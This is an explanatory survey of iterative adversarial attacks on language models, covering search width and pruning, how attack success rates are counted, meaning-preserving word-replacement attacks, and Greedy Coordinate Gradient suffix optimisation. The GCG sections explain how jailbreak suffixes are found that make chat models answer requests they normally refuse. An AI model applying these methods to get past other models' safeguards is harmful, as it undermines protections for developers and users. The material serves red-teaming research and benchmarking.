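# Adaptive search in iterative adversarial attacks on language models: how candidates are kept, pruned and scored across rounds

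## How an iterative attack works

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model produces an output the attacker chose. Such inputs are older than language models. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. It reports that in 2013 two groups independently discovered that gradient-based optimisation finds adversarial inputs for neural networks. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Text is harder to alter because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and the altered text may also have to keep its meaning.

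Most work on attacking language models deals with jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a response that the model's developer meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from what its user wanted.

An iterative attack tries many inputs on a language model, called the target model. It scores the results and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Each input, or piece of an input, that the search may try is called a candidate.

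### The loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes iterative attacks in general as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects which to keep, and updates the starting point for the next pass. One pass is a round, and a candidate that the attacker keeps for a later round is a survivor. Pruning means discarding the others, either before sending them to the target model or after scoring their results. The width of the search is the largest number of survivors after a round, and the branching factor is the number of new candidates the attacker makes from each survivor.

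The update step varies most between attacks. A gradient-based attack typically replaces the current input with an edited version. A genetic or tree search updates a pool of candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the attacker model, the language model that writes the candidates, so information from earlier rounds is stored in those weights as well as in a list of texts. Human testers also run the loop, editing whichever candidate came closest to succeeding in the previous round.

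Almost any procedure with a memory fits this description, so the description is more useful for naming the parts of an attack than for explaining how it works. The interesting differences between attacks are how much they keep from each round and what their scores measure.

### What the attacker can observe

The choice of score depends on access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

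An attacker with full access to the target model's weights can compute a loss, a number that falls as the model gives a higher probability to a chosen output, such as a reply that opens with "Certainly". The attacker can also compute gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a change in each part of the input. Gradients therefore improve both the proposed candidates and the scoring.

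At the middle level of access, the attacker sees output probabilities but not weights. The attacker can still compute a loss if the probabilities cover the chosen output, but has no gradient to suggest which changes to try and must find improvements by testing them.

At the most restricted level of access, the attacker sees only the generated text. The score then usually comes from a judge, which is a model or rule that rates the target model's response. A judge's rating is coarser than a loss and can be wrong. A yes-or-no rule, for example, gives a near miss and a flat refusal the same score, so the attack can't use it to choose between them.

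NIST similarly divides attacks on classifiers into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only its final label. Both fall under NIST's glossary definition of *query access*, which requires only that an attacker can send queries to a trained model and receive predictions or generations. An attacker without the weights can also compute a loss on a proxy model, a local model used to estimate how a candidate would score on the target without querying it. This relies on the two models ranking candidates similarly.

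### Keeping one survivor or two

In this harmless example with invented numbers, a tester wants a chatbot to rhyme its answer to a plain question about the weather, without asking for rhyme outright. An attacker model writes five versions of the question. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 10 for rhyme, and a score of 8 or more counts as success. The branching factor is two, meaning the attacker writes two new versions of each one that is kept.

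| Candidate | Score in round 1 | Scores of its two children in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 and 5 |
| B | 5 | 9 and 4 |
| C | 3 | pruned |
| D | 2 | pruned |
| E | 1 | pruned |

With a width of one, the search keeps A and discards B. After seven calls to the target model (five, then two), its best score is still 6. With a width of two, the search keeps both parents and finds B's child, which scores 9. The narrower search misses this child because it selects candidates by their current scores, which in this case wrongly predicted how well their descendants would score.

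The wider search also used more calls, nine against seven. A fair comparison would give the narrow search two more calls to make two children from A's better child. If those score 7 and 6, the narrow search still fails with the same number of calls. If one of them scores 9, the narrow search succeeds, and keeping B gave the wider search no advantage. Pruning B was risky in either case, and only experiments can show how often it helps.

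### Counting successes and costs

Testers usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test goals for which at least one permitted attempt satisfies the judge. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts goals, not attacks. If a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals and succeeds exactly once on ten of the goals, the attack success rate is 20%, although only 1% of the attempts worked. A tester can raise the rate just by allowing more attempts.

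A rate therefore means little without its cost, and the cost has several parts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend recording them separately:

- calls to the target model, which the query budget limits
- calls to the judge
- calls to the attacker model
- gradient computations
- tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write, since a long response costs more than a short one

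Their benchmark shows why a single query total is not enough to compare attacks. PAIR, an attack in which an attacker model revises its prompt after each rating, could draw up to nine responses per goal from the target model, with other models doing the rewriting and rating. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search over a short string of tokens, drew only one final response per goal, but it ran for 250 steps with a batch of 512 candidates at each, or about 128,000 candidate evaluations, plus the gradients. Whether those evaluations count as queries is partly a matter of convention. Nasr and colleagues count them when they describe the resources GCG needs.

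Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power for their own attacks because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, not how much computation it takes to break. That assumption is sensible for testing defences, but it doesn't help decide which of two searches is better.

### What repetition alone achieves

Before crediting a search with anything, it helps to know what plain repetition would have done. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Since the attempts are independent, the probability that all K of them fail is the product of K such terms, (1 − p)^K. Any other outcome includes a success, so:

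P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01. The chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and about 98% after 400, even though no single attempt becomes more effective.

This arithmetic undermines some published comparisons. A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their method, which varies the target model's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method drew 392 responses per goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single response after 500 steps of optimisation. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence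 that either method is better.

The formula holds for a single goal but generally fails if p is an average over many goals. If one goal has p = 0.5 and another never succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the formula gives 94% after ten attempts, but the true attack success rate levels off at 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2 chat models. Across most sampling settings, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20%, yet the rate within 49 attempts rose with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Higher temperature had moved more goals from a practically zero chance of success per attempt to a slight one, which becomes considerable over 49 attempts.

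Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 test prompts. On each prompt, failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. Averaged over prompts, success improved much more slowly, and for most models the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, a·K^(−b). A small group of very resistant prompts causes the slowdown. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of goals near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). Every prompt eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B, so it lacked such a group, and its average improved faster than any power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law, but the single-goal formula doesn't depend on the shape of the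 average curve.

Recent figures for Anthropic's Claude models also fall below the simple formula. On one prompt-injection benchmark, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The formula gives about 3%. For the older Opus 4.8 the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%, where the formula gives about 7%. Rounding explains part of the shortfall but not all of it. Unequal goals would produce a gap in this direction, and so could attempts that resemble one another. (The later Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).)

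### When attempts are not independent

Attempts that are meant to be independent may be one attempt repeated. One arm of the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) sent the same encoded text 100 times to a target model with its randomness switched off, so the results differed only because of how the server happened to group requests. To detect this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses per goal by the number of attempts. Most of its main experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The check is quick and seems worth doing routinely.

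Iterative attacks break independence on purpose. Once earlier results influence the next candidate, there is no single p. The chance of success within K attempts becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

where each term p_t is the chance that attempt t succeeds given that all the attempts before it failed. Useful feedback pushes later terms up. A search stuck with a poor survivor, like the one that kept only A, may see them fall. The one-attempt rate reveals p₁ and nothing about the rest, so nobody can extrapolate from it.

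The number of successes in each round doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which each jailbreak first worked. For Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search in which an attacker model branches out from its best prompts, 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. New successes had dropped sharply by the third step. The study concludes that deeper iteration brings diminishing returns. That may be right in practice, but easy goals drop out early under any method, including blind repetition, so most successes would come early even if the feedback were helping. Telling the two explanations apart would require a run of independent attempts on the same goals with the same budget.

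### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The literature uses "adaptive" to describe both adaptive search and defence-specific attacks. In adaptive search, earlier results influence which candidates come next. Nguyen and colleagues use this sense when they warn that adaptive attacks need not fit the repeated-attempt formula. In a defence-specific attack, the attacker changes strategy to counter the design of a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues use "adaptive" in this second sense, and NIST's usage is close to theirs, tying the term to the attacker's knowledge of the protections in place.

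An attack can use feedback without being designed for the defence it targets. For example, a researcher who runs standard GCG against a new defence uses feedback in every round but may never consider how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues criticise defence papers for this habit. A tester can also study a defence, write one input designed for it and send it once, without using any feedback. The two approaches can be combined. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time with feedback alone, and 95% when the attacker also had full knowledge of how the defence worked.

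## Replacing words while preserving meaning

Some older iterative attacks on language models change a few words of a text so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it the same way. The target model is usually a classifier, such as one that labels film reviews positive or negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing "film" to "films" made a classifier label a negative one-line review positive.

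A word-replacement attack needs a rule for which replacements to permit. It also needs a way to search among them, because it can't try every combination. A text of W words with T permitted replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, since each word can stay the same or be replaced in T ways, and the unaltered text doesn't count. Twenty words with five replacements each give about 3.7 quadrillion altered versions.

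### Comparing searches on the same replacements

Papers that introduced a new search often also loosened the rules on replacements, so readers couldn't tell which change had raised the success rate. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, kept the rules fixed and changed only the search. They attacked classifiers built on the language model BERT and on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. They scored each candidate as one minus the probability that the target model gave to the correct label, so the attacker needs the model's probabilities but not its weights.

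Greedy search tries every permitted replacement of every word, keeps the best resulting text and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several texts each round. A method that needs less computation ranks the words once, for instance by deleting each in turn and measuring the change in score, then replaces them in that order, choosing the best replacement for each. The genetic algorithm keeps 60 texts, which it alters and recombines for up to 20 rounds, favouring those with high scores. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts and mixes each with the best texts found so far.

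The costs differ a great deal. For a review of 100 words with ten replacements each, greedy search scores up to 1,000 candidates in every round. Ranking by deletion takes 100 calls to the target model, plus ten for each word it then replaces. These are the results for BERT on Yelp business reviews, with no cap on calls:

| Search | Success, strict synonyms | Average calls per success, strict synonyms | Success, looser dictionary |
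|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% |

Keeping eight candidates per round instead of one raised the success rate by about three percentage points but took nearly seven times as many calls. Yoo and colleagues also compared the searches under query budgets of up to 20,000 calls on Yelp and 3,000 on shorter texts. On both review datasets, word ranking did best at small budgets, greedy and beam search overtook it at larger ones, and the genetic algorithm and particle swarm trailed. On a dataset of sentence pairs, ranking didn't help enough to justify the calls it used. The genetic algorithm had the worst trade-off between success rate and calls, using more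 calls than the width-8 beam in 11 of 15 settings and achieving a higher success rate in only one.

These target models are long out of date, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The last column is still relevant because it shows that switching to a looser dictionary raised greedy search's result from 39.5% to 93.2%, far more than any change of search method did.

### The similarity threshold

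Most of these attacks filter replacements with a similarity threshold. An encoder model converts the original text and the altered version into vectors, and the attack discards any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original is below a set minimum. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The attack applies this filter before querying the target model, so the filter uses none of the query budget.

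Suppose a word problem says that Mia picks 12 apples and gives away 5, and asks how many she has. The correct answer is 7. An attack tries four replacements for "gives away" (the numbers are invented):

| Replacement | Similarity | Same question? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| hands out | 0.94 | yes | 7 |
| receives | 0.88 | no | 17 |
| donates | 0.84 | yes | 17 |
| buys | 0.76 | no | 17 |

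With a minimum similarity of 0.90, only "hands out" remains, and the attack fails because "donates", the one replacement that exposes a real error, has been removed. A minimum of 0.80 admits "donates" but also "receives", which changes the question so that 17 is the right answer. An automatic check that expects 7 counts both as successes. A minimum of 0.70 also admits "buys", another false success. No minimum admits "donates" and excludes "receives", because "receives" has the higher similarity score. Real encoders can make the same mistake, since words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences. Many attacks therefore use word lists from encoders adjusted to push opposites apart.

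Morris and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on this threshold. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. Texts from TextFooler, a word-ranking attack, averaged 3.28, and those from a genetic attack averaged 2.70. They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, without changing the search. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The grammar checker accounts for some of that drop, but most of the original successes depended on lenient rules about similarity or grammar.

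### Adaptive Greedy Binary Search

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, bring word replacement to chat models with a method called Adaptive Greedy Binary Search. It rewrites a question clause by clause:

1. Split the prompt into clauses and treat the end of each as a checkpoint.
2. Mask a verb or plural noun, and have BERT rank up to 13,000 words by how well they fit the gap.
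3. Insert a word, starting from the middle of the ranking.
4. At the checkpoint, compare the rewritten text so far with the original. If the similarity is below 0.80, move 50 places towards likelier words. If it is above 0.80, move 50 places towards less likely ones.
5. Go on to the next clause, starting from the rewritten text.

The threshold therefore works less like a filter than like a thermostat setting. Zhang and colleagues call it adaptive, but in their experiments it stays at 0.80, and the position in the ranking is what moves. In their pseudocode the new position takes effect only at the next checkpoint, so a word that pushed the similarity too low remains in the text. The average similarity of the finished texts is about 0.80, the threshold itself, which suggests that a fair number fall below it. (The pseudocode also reverses the direction of the steps given in the main text. Followed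 literally, it would move further from the original meaning just when the text had already drifted too far.)

It is also unclear whether the method keeps a beam. The paper describes it as beam search, but the pseudocode carries a single sentence forward. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, a later version of the paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues, gives a beam width of four, but its procedure still updates one sentence. The update rule gets all its feedback from BERT and does not use the target model's replies, which makes the attack closer to a one-shot method than to adaptive search.

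Zhang and colleagues report higher success rates on arithmetic than elsewhere. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rates are 90.9% against GPT-4 Turbo and 68.4% against GPT-4o. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, they are 37.4% and 20.2%. The researchers told the models to answer the maths problems without intermediate steps, which may be why GPT-4 Turbo solved only 27.5% of the unaltered ones.

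The GSM8K figures seem to rest on very few questions. The paper gives a sample of 300, but an accuracy of 27.5% would then mean 82.5 correct answers. All the GSM8K accuracies in the main results are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a sample of 40. The 90.9% success rate would then mean ten successes out of eleven. The later version reports the same figures but gives a sample of 1,000. Results also vary widely between runs with the same listed settings. The success rate against Qwen2.5-14B is 77.8% in one table and 28.6% in another, and against Llama 3.1 8B it is 57.1% and 90.0%.

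That variation makes the threshold test hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared settings of 0.3 and 0.8 on GSM8K, and the looser setting, 0.3, did worse on all four models, with 54.5% against 90.9% for GPT-4. Loosening the threshold steers the search towards different words, whereas loosening a filter could only add candidates, so success could rise or fall. Still, one would expect a more distorted question to produce more wrong answers. They tried nothing above 0.8, so the experiment can't show how much a tighter threshold would reduce success. In a separate test, moving through the ranking did better than always taking the middle word on all four models, including 90.9% against 36.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. That is some evidence for the adjustment, though it comes from the same small and noisy benchmark.

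### Choosing words when only the label is visible

Many services return a label and no probabilities, so the score that Yoo and colleagues used isn't available.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing score with repeated trials. It looks for a small set of words that, when kept fixed, nearly always preserves the label even if the other words are altered at random. The set's retention is the share of these random variants that keep the same label. Once the attack has found a set with high retention, it replaces those words with near-synonyms.

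Measuring retention takes calls to the target model, and most sets don't warrant many. PivotAttack treats the choice as a best-arm problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each set of words is a slot machine, and each pull is one call on one random variant. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each set's retention. It uses the next calls to test the weakest set above the required level of 0.85 and the strongest one below it. Suppose "great" has an estimated retention of 0.88, "plot" 0.70 with an upper bound of 0.90, and "the" 0.30 with an upper bound of 0.50. The next calls go to "great" and "plot", and none to "the", because more data could still reverse the order of the first two.

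The search adds one word to the set at a time and keeps only the best set each round. Liang and colleagues say that beam search could find better sets but would use too many calls. Even without it, this stage may take up to 80% of the query budget.

The confidence bounds are less rigorous than they sound. Before the main search, the attack tests five random variants of each text and drops texts whose label looks too hard to change. If the label stays the same in all five, the paper's formula puts the lower bound on retention at δ^(1/5), where δ is the permitted chance of error. Liang and colleagues set δ to 0.85, which gives a bound of 0.97. A conventional δ of 0.05 would give 0.55. For the main search they also allow a tolerance of 0.9, so the formal guarantee is that the chosen set comes within 0.9 of the best retention at least 15% of the time. This is almost meaningless because retention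 only runs from 0 to 1, so the case for the method has to rest on its results.

With 100 calls per text, PivotAttack usually beat seven other label-only attacks, often narrowly. Against an LSTM on Yelp, it succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the next-best attack. Against BERT, it tied with another attack at 9.7% but changed about half as many words. Against a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task, it succeeded 32.1% of the time on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, compared with 30.0% for the runner-up. Its highest success rate, 93.5% on a ten-topic task, was against a Qwen2.5 that had not been trained for the task and labelled only 23.7% of the original texts correctly.

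Liang and colleagues also varied the budget from 50 to 500 calls on two sets of film reviews. They report that PivotAttack led at every budget and that, when attacking the trained Qwen2.5, its lead over the other methods grew with the budget. They plot these results without giving exact numbers. In the ablations, replacing the chosen set of words with a random one lowered success at 100 calls from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR. At 300 calls, removing the best-arm step lowered success from 15.2% to 13.6% on Yelp and from 49.8% to 46.3% on MR. Choosing words carefully helps, but random choice achieved most of the same success rate, much as it did for Yoo and colleagues.

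### Sampling positions instead of settling them

PivotAttack starts from the original text and works towards a changed label. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces random words until the label changes, then tries to bring the text back towards the original without losing the new label.

Their objection to earlier attacks of this kind is that greedy search settles one position, moves on and never returns. If the best text needs a particular pair of replacements at words 3 and 9, a search that has already fixed word 3 differently can't reach it. LBA keeps every position that the random start changed open to revision. In each round it picks one of them at random, inserts a random synonym, and accepts or rejects the result before calling the target model. The acceptance rate is adapted from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is too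 complex to sample directly:

α = min(1, π(new) g(current | new) / (π(current) g(new | current)))

Here π is high for texts that look both effective and close to the original, and g adjusts for differences in similarity between the two texts. The attack estimates effectiveness by counting how often each position appeared in texts that changed the label in earlier rounds. It compares α with a random number, so it sometimes accepts a candidate that looks worse, which can help the search move on from a poor text it had kept. The position counts seem to help, since 28.8% of accepted candidates changed the label with them and 21.8% without them.

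All the label-only attacks in the comparison share the same random start and therefore the same success rate, so they are compared by how few words they change. Against BERT on MR with 50 calls, LBA changed 14.0% of the words and the next best attack changed 21.6%. With 150 calls, the gap narrowed to 12.1% against 14.4%. On long IMDB film reviews with 400 calls, LBA changed 4.2% and the next best attack 14.1%. Against GPT-4o on MR, the figures were 19.8% and 31.8%.

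LBA's larger advantage on long texts is consistent with the idea that greedy searches lock themselves out of good combinations. But LBA also rejects weak candidates without using a call, and Guo and colleagues didn't test a version of LBA that can change each position only once, so their results don't separate the two explanations. LBA can also lock itself out of good combinations, because its search never considers words that the random start left unchanged.

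PivotAttack and LBA can't be ranked by their headline success rates, because the two papers report very different results for the same older attack, LeapAttack. Against BERT on MR with 100 calls, Liang and colleagues report that LeapAttack had a success rate of 37.6% with 5.0% of words changed, while Guo and colleagues report 93.6% with 17.0%. The two BERT classifiers may differ, but most of the gap probably comes from Liang and colleagues' limit on how many words an attack may change.

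### Whether readers agree that the meaning survived

On Yelp, PivotAttack's altered texts have an average similarity of 99.5% to the originals, compared with 99.3% or 99.4% for rival attacks. These scores are almost no use for judging whether meaning was preserved, because the reviews average 133 words and one or two replacements barely change the score for a whole text, even if one of them reverses the reviewer's verdict. PivotAttack also selects the words most likely to reverse it. Liang and colleagues write that changing one pair it selected "destroys the positive sentiment". If the sentiment is gone, the model's new label is correct. Their human study asked ten people whether the attack's choice of words was predictable and reasonable, but did not establish whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

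Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two datasets. The volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time on long IMDB reviews but only 70.4% on short MR reviews. If the MR rate holds for all of LBA's successful attacks on that dataset, counting only those that keep the original label lowers its success rate from 93.6% to about 66%. That estimate is probably too low, because people would also mislabel some unaltered reviews, and the study doesn't report how many. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, gave the correct label for 91.5% of the unaltered MR reviews and 66.2% of LBA's versions, so most of the mislabelling on MR seems to result from LBA's changes.

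Older studies found the same weakness. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers rated TextFooler's replacements the best of the attacks tested, but rated only 22% and 24% of them above "somewhat agree" on the study's two measures of meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that similarity filters don't reliably remove replacements that change the meaning. Longer texts again seem to keep their meaning better. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people labelled altered IMDB reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals.

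Searching makes the problem worse. An attack keeps any replacement that changes the model's label, and when a filter mistakenly allows a replacement that changes the meaning, the label is likely to change too. *Double Perturbation* (2021) offers some direct evidence. Annotators found that a synonym swap preserved the sentiment of 85% of original sentences, but only 71% of the sentences that a search had identified as vulnerable to the swap.

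Methods for checking whether word replacements preserve meaning have changed unevenly. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) still treats a similarity above 0.98 as a sign that replacements are faithful. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) instead uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It justifies this choice by citing Morris and colleagues for a 38% rate of changed meaning, but their 38% refers to grammatical errors. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has a language model rate the similarity, and *perturber* (2026) asks one directly whether two texts mean the same. *perturber* also measures how much of the wording changed, because a judge's approval means little when the texts are nearly identical. Asking directly comes closer to measuring whether meaning is preserved, but it adds a model call for every pair checked, and the judge can make its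 own errors. In *perturber*'s tests, the judge tended to read a reorganised data file as a changed message.

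## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: one survivor per round

Unlike the word-replacement attacks above, Greedy Coordinate Gradient doesn't have to preserve a text's meaning. It leaves the user's request unchanged, adds a short suffix of tokens that needn't make sense to a reader, and improves the suffix one token at a time. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to make chat models answer requests they normally refuse. The attacker needs the target model's weights. The search carries a single suffix from each round to the next.

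### The loss

The same search has harmless uses. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage that falsely says the BBC develops macOS. The model still answered "Apple" when asked who develops it. They then used GCG to find a 20-token suffix that, when added to the passage, made the model answer "BBC".

The search tries to minimise this loss:

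L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_m | x, t₁ … t_(m−1))]

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and t₁ to t_m are the tokens of the chosen output. Suppose the model gives "BBC" a probability of 2% and, once it has written that, gives a full stop 90%. The loss is −ln 0.02 − ln 0.9, or about 4.0. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 30%, the loss falls to 1.3. (These probabilities are invented.)

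For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues chose a target output that agrees to the request and restates it. Restating matters because a suffix could produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject. The loss covers only the agreement and restatement, so the attack relies on the model continuing to comply afterward.

### A shortlist from the gradient

Greedy search over synonyms has few enough permitted replacements to try them all. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and testing each takes a pass through the model, so GCG uses the gradient to narrow down which ones to test.

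The loss depends on which token occupies each position, and the gradient at position i has one entry, g_i(v), for every token v in the vocabulary. These entries give a straight-line estimate of the loss after a replacement:

L(new suffix) ≈ L(current suffix) + g_i(v) − g_i(current token)

For each of the 20 suffix positions, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible replacements. The whole shortlist takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. GCG then draws 512 replacements from it at random, measures the actual loss of each resulting suffix, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss.

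The gradient's estimates are too inaccurate to pick the winner. They describe how the loss would respond to a very small change in the current token, but replacing one token with another is a large change, and the loss can curve a lot over that distance. Suppose the current loss is 4.0 and the gradient predicts 1.0 for one replacement and 2.1 for another, but the actual losses are 4.4 and 1.3. Choosing by gradient alone would select the first and make the suffix worse. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the estimate also mixes whether the new token's vector lies in a helpful direction with how far away it is. A distant token in a mediocre direction can therefore outrank a nearby one in a good direction, even though a straight-line estimate is least reliable over long distances.

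*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this division of labour to save time. It predicts the gradient instead of computing it, but still picks the winner by exact loss.

The gradient's contribution to GCG is less clear than the method's name suggests. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four newer models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, limiting each method to roughly the computation of one original GCG run. It ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached. HotFlip, which takes the gradient's first choice without testing it, came last by a significant margin. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. RAL, which fills the shortlist using random numbers instead of a gradient, averaged about 5, and the difference from GCG was not statistically significant.

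That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gradient, because RAL tries 32 candidates per round and GCG tries 512, so RAL completes many more rounds with the same computation. PAL, the gradient-based method that RAL is derived from, ranked about 3. The gap between PAL and RAL exceeds the 1.48 places required for significance in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, although PAL's batches are also larger. So the gradient probably helps, but measuring the actual loss matters much more.

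Success also depends on how the batch is spread over the suffix. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position per round and tests all its replacements there, whereas GCG spreads its batch over every position. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 candidates per round. When the target model had to output an exact string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna 7B and AutoPrompt 25%. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 57% and 3%. The difference was smaller when any compliant answer counted, with rates of 99% and 95% on Vicuna and 56% and 45% on Llama 2.

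### What one run costs and discards

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps, and each step is one round:

500 rounds × 512 candidates = 256,000 evaluations

The 500 gradient computations add little to this. According to Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, the 512 forward passes take most of the time, which is why they and others filter the batch with a proxy model first. They measured 9.2 seconds per round against Llama 2 on one A100 processor, or about 77 minutes for a full run. If one suffix has to work for many goals, each evaluation takes a pass per goal. Zou and colleagues used 25 goals, which would mean up to 6.4 million passes. (The true number is lower, because they added goals gradually, each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.)

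GCG keeps 500 of the 256,000 candidates, one per round, and discards the rest. In the algorithm printed in Zou and colleagues' paper, the best new candidate replaces its parent even if its loss is higher.

All 512 candidates in a round differ from the same parent by one token, so the dropped ones are less varied than their number suggests, but some were still worth having. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, plotted the losses of all the candidates from one run against Llama 2. Some with a low loss failed to jailbreak the model, and many with a higher loss succeeded. In the low-loss failures, the loss was concentrated on the first token of the chosen output, so the model was likely to open with a refusal. Once it did, the low losses on the later tokens no longer mattered.

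Liao and Sun then kept every candidate and tried them all on the target model. On 30 goals, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 77%. As in the first section, the comparison is unequal, because standard GCG made one attempt per goal and the new version made up to 256,000. For each goal on which it succeeded, the new version found about 12,000 working suffixes, or 5% of the attempts.

Liao and Sun optimised one suffix for many goals and, to save memory, stored only the lowest-loss suffix at each step. Trying all the stored suffixes raised success from 23% to 83%. Many of the successful suffixes that GCG missed had therefore survived one round before it replaced them. Zou and colleagues saw something similar when they tried suffixes on models not used in the search. Success on those models rose during the first half of a run and then declined, while the loss kept falling slowly.

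So the lowest loss at the end of a run is a poor guide to which suffix to use. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives some reason to think the search also loses something by not building on other candidates. It used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, a harmless way to study what the feature represents. Searches run in parallel often ended with drastically different losses, so a single search may end with a much higher loss than another would have.

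Loosening the rule within a single search has helped less. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) let GCG sometimes keep a candidate that wasn't the best. Against Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by checking for refusal phrases, but hardly changed when GPT-4o judged the responses. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar change and found success rates about the same. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) introduces I-GCG, which draws on several of the best candidates in each batch and can change more than one position at a time.

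### Ten short searches instead of one long one

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, spread the budget over several searches. Their method, BOSS, runs a GCG-type search ten times for 30 steps each. The ten searches start from the same suffix and diverge because they sample different replacements. BOSS keeps four of the ten results and continues each for another 50 steps:

10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 300 + 200 = 500 steps

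That is the length of the single run they compare it with. Both versions use batches of 128, so each evaluates 64,000 candidates, a quarter as many as in Zou and colleagues' experiments. BOSS still keeps one survivor per round within each short search, but no suffix it produces has been through more than 80 updates. In plain GCG, where an update changes one token, 80 updates change each position four times on average, compared with 25 times in the single longer run.

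The final choice is among all fourteen results, ten from the first stage and four from the second. It can therefore come from a short search that BOSS did not continue.

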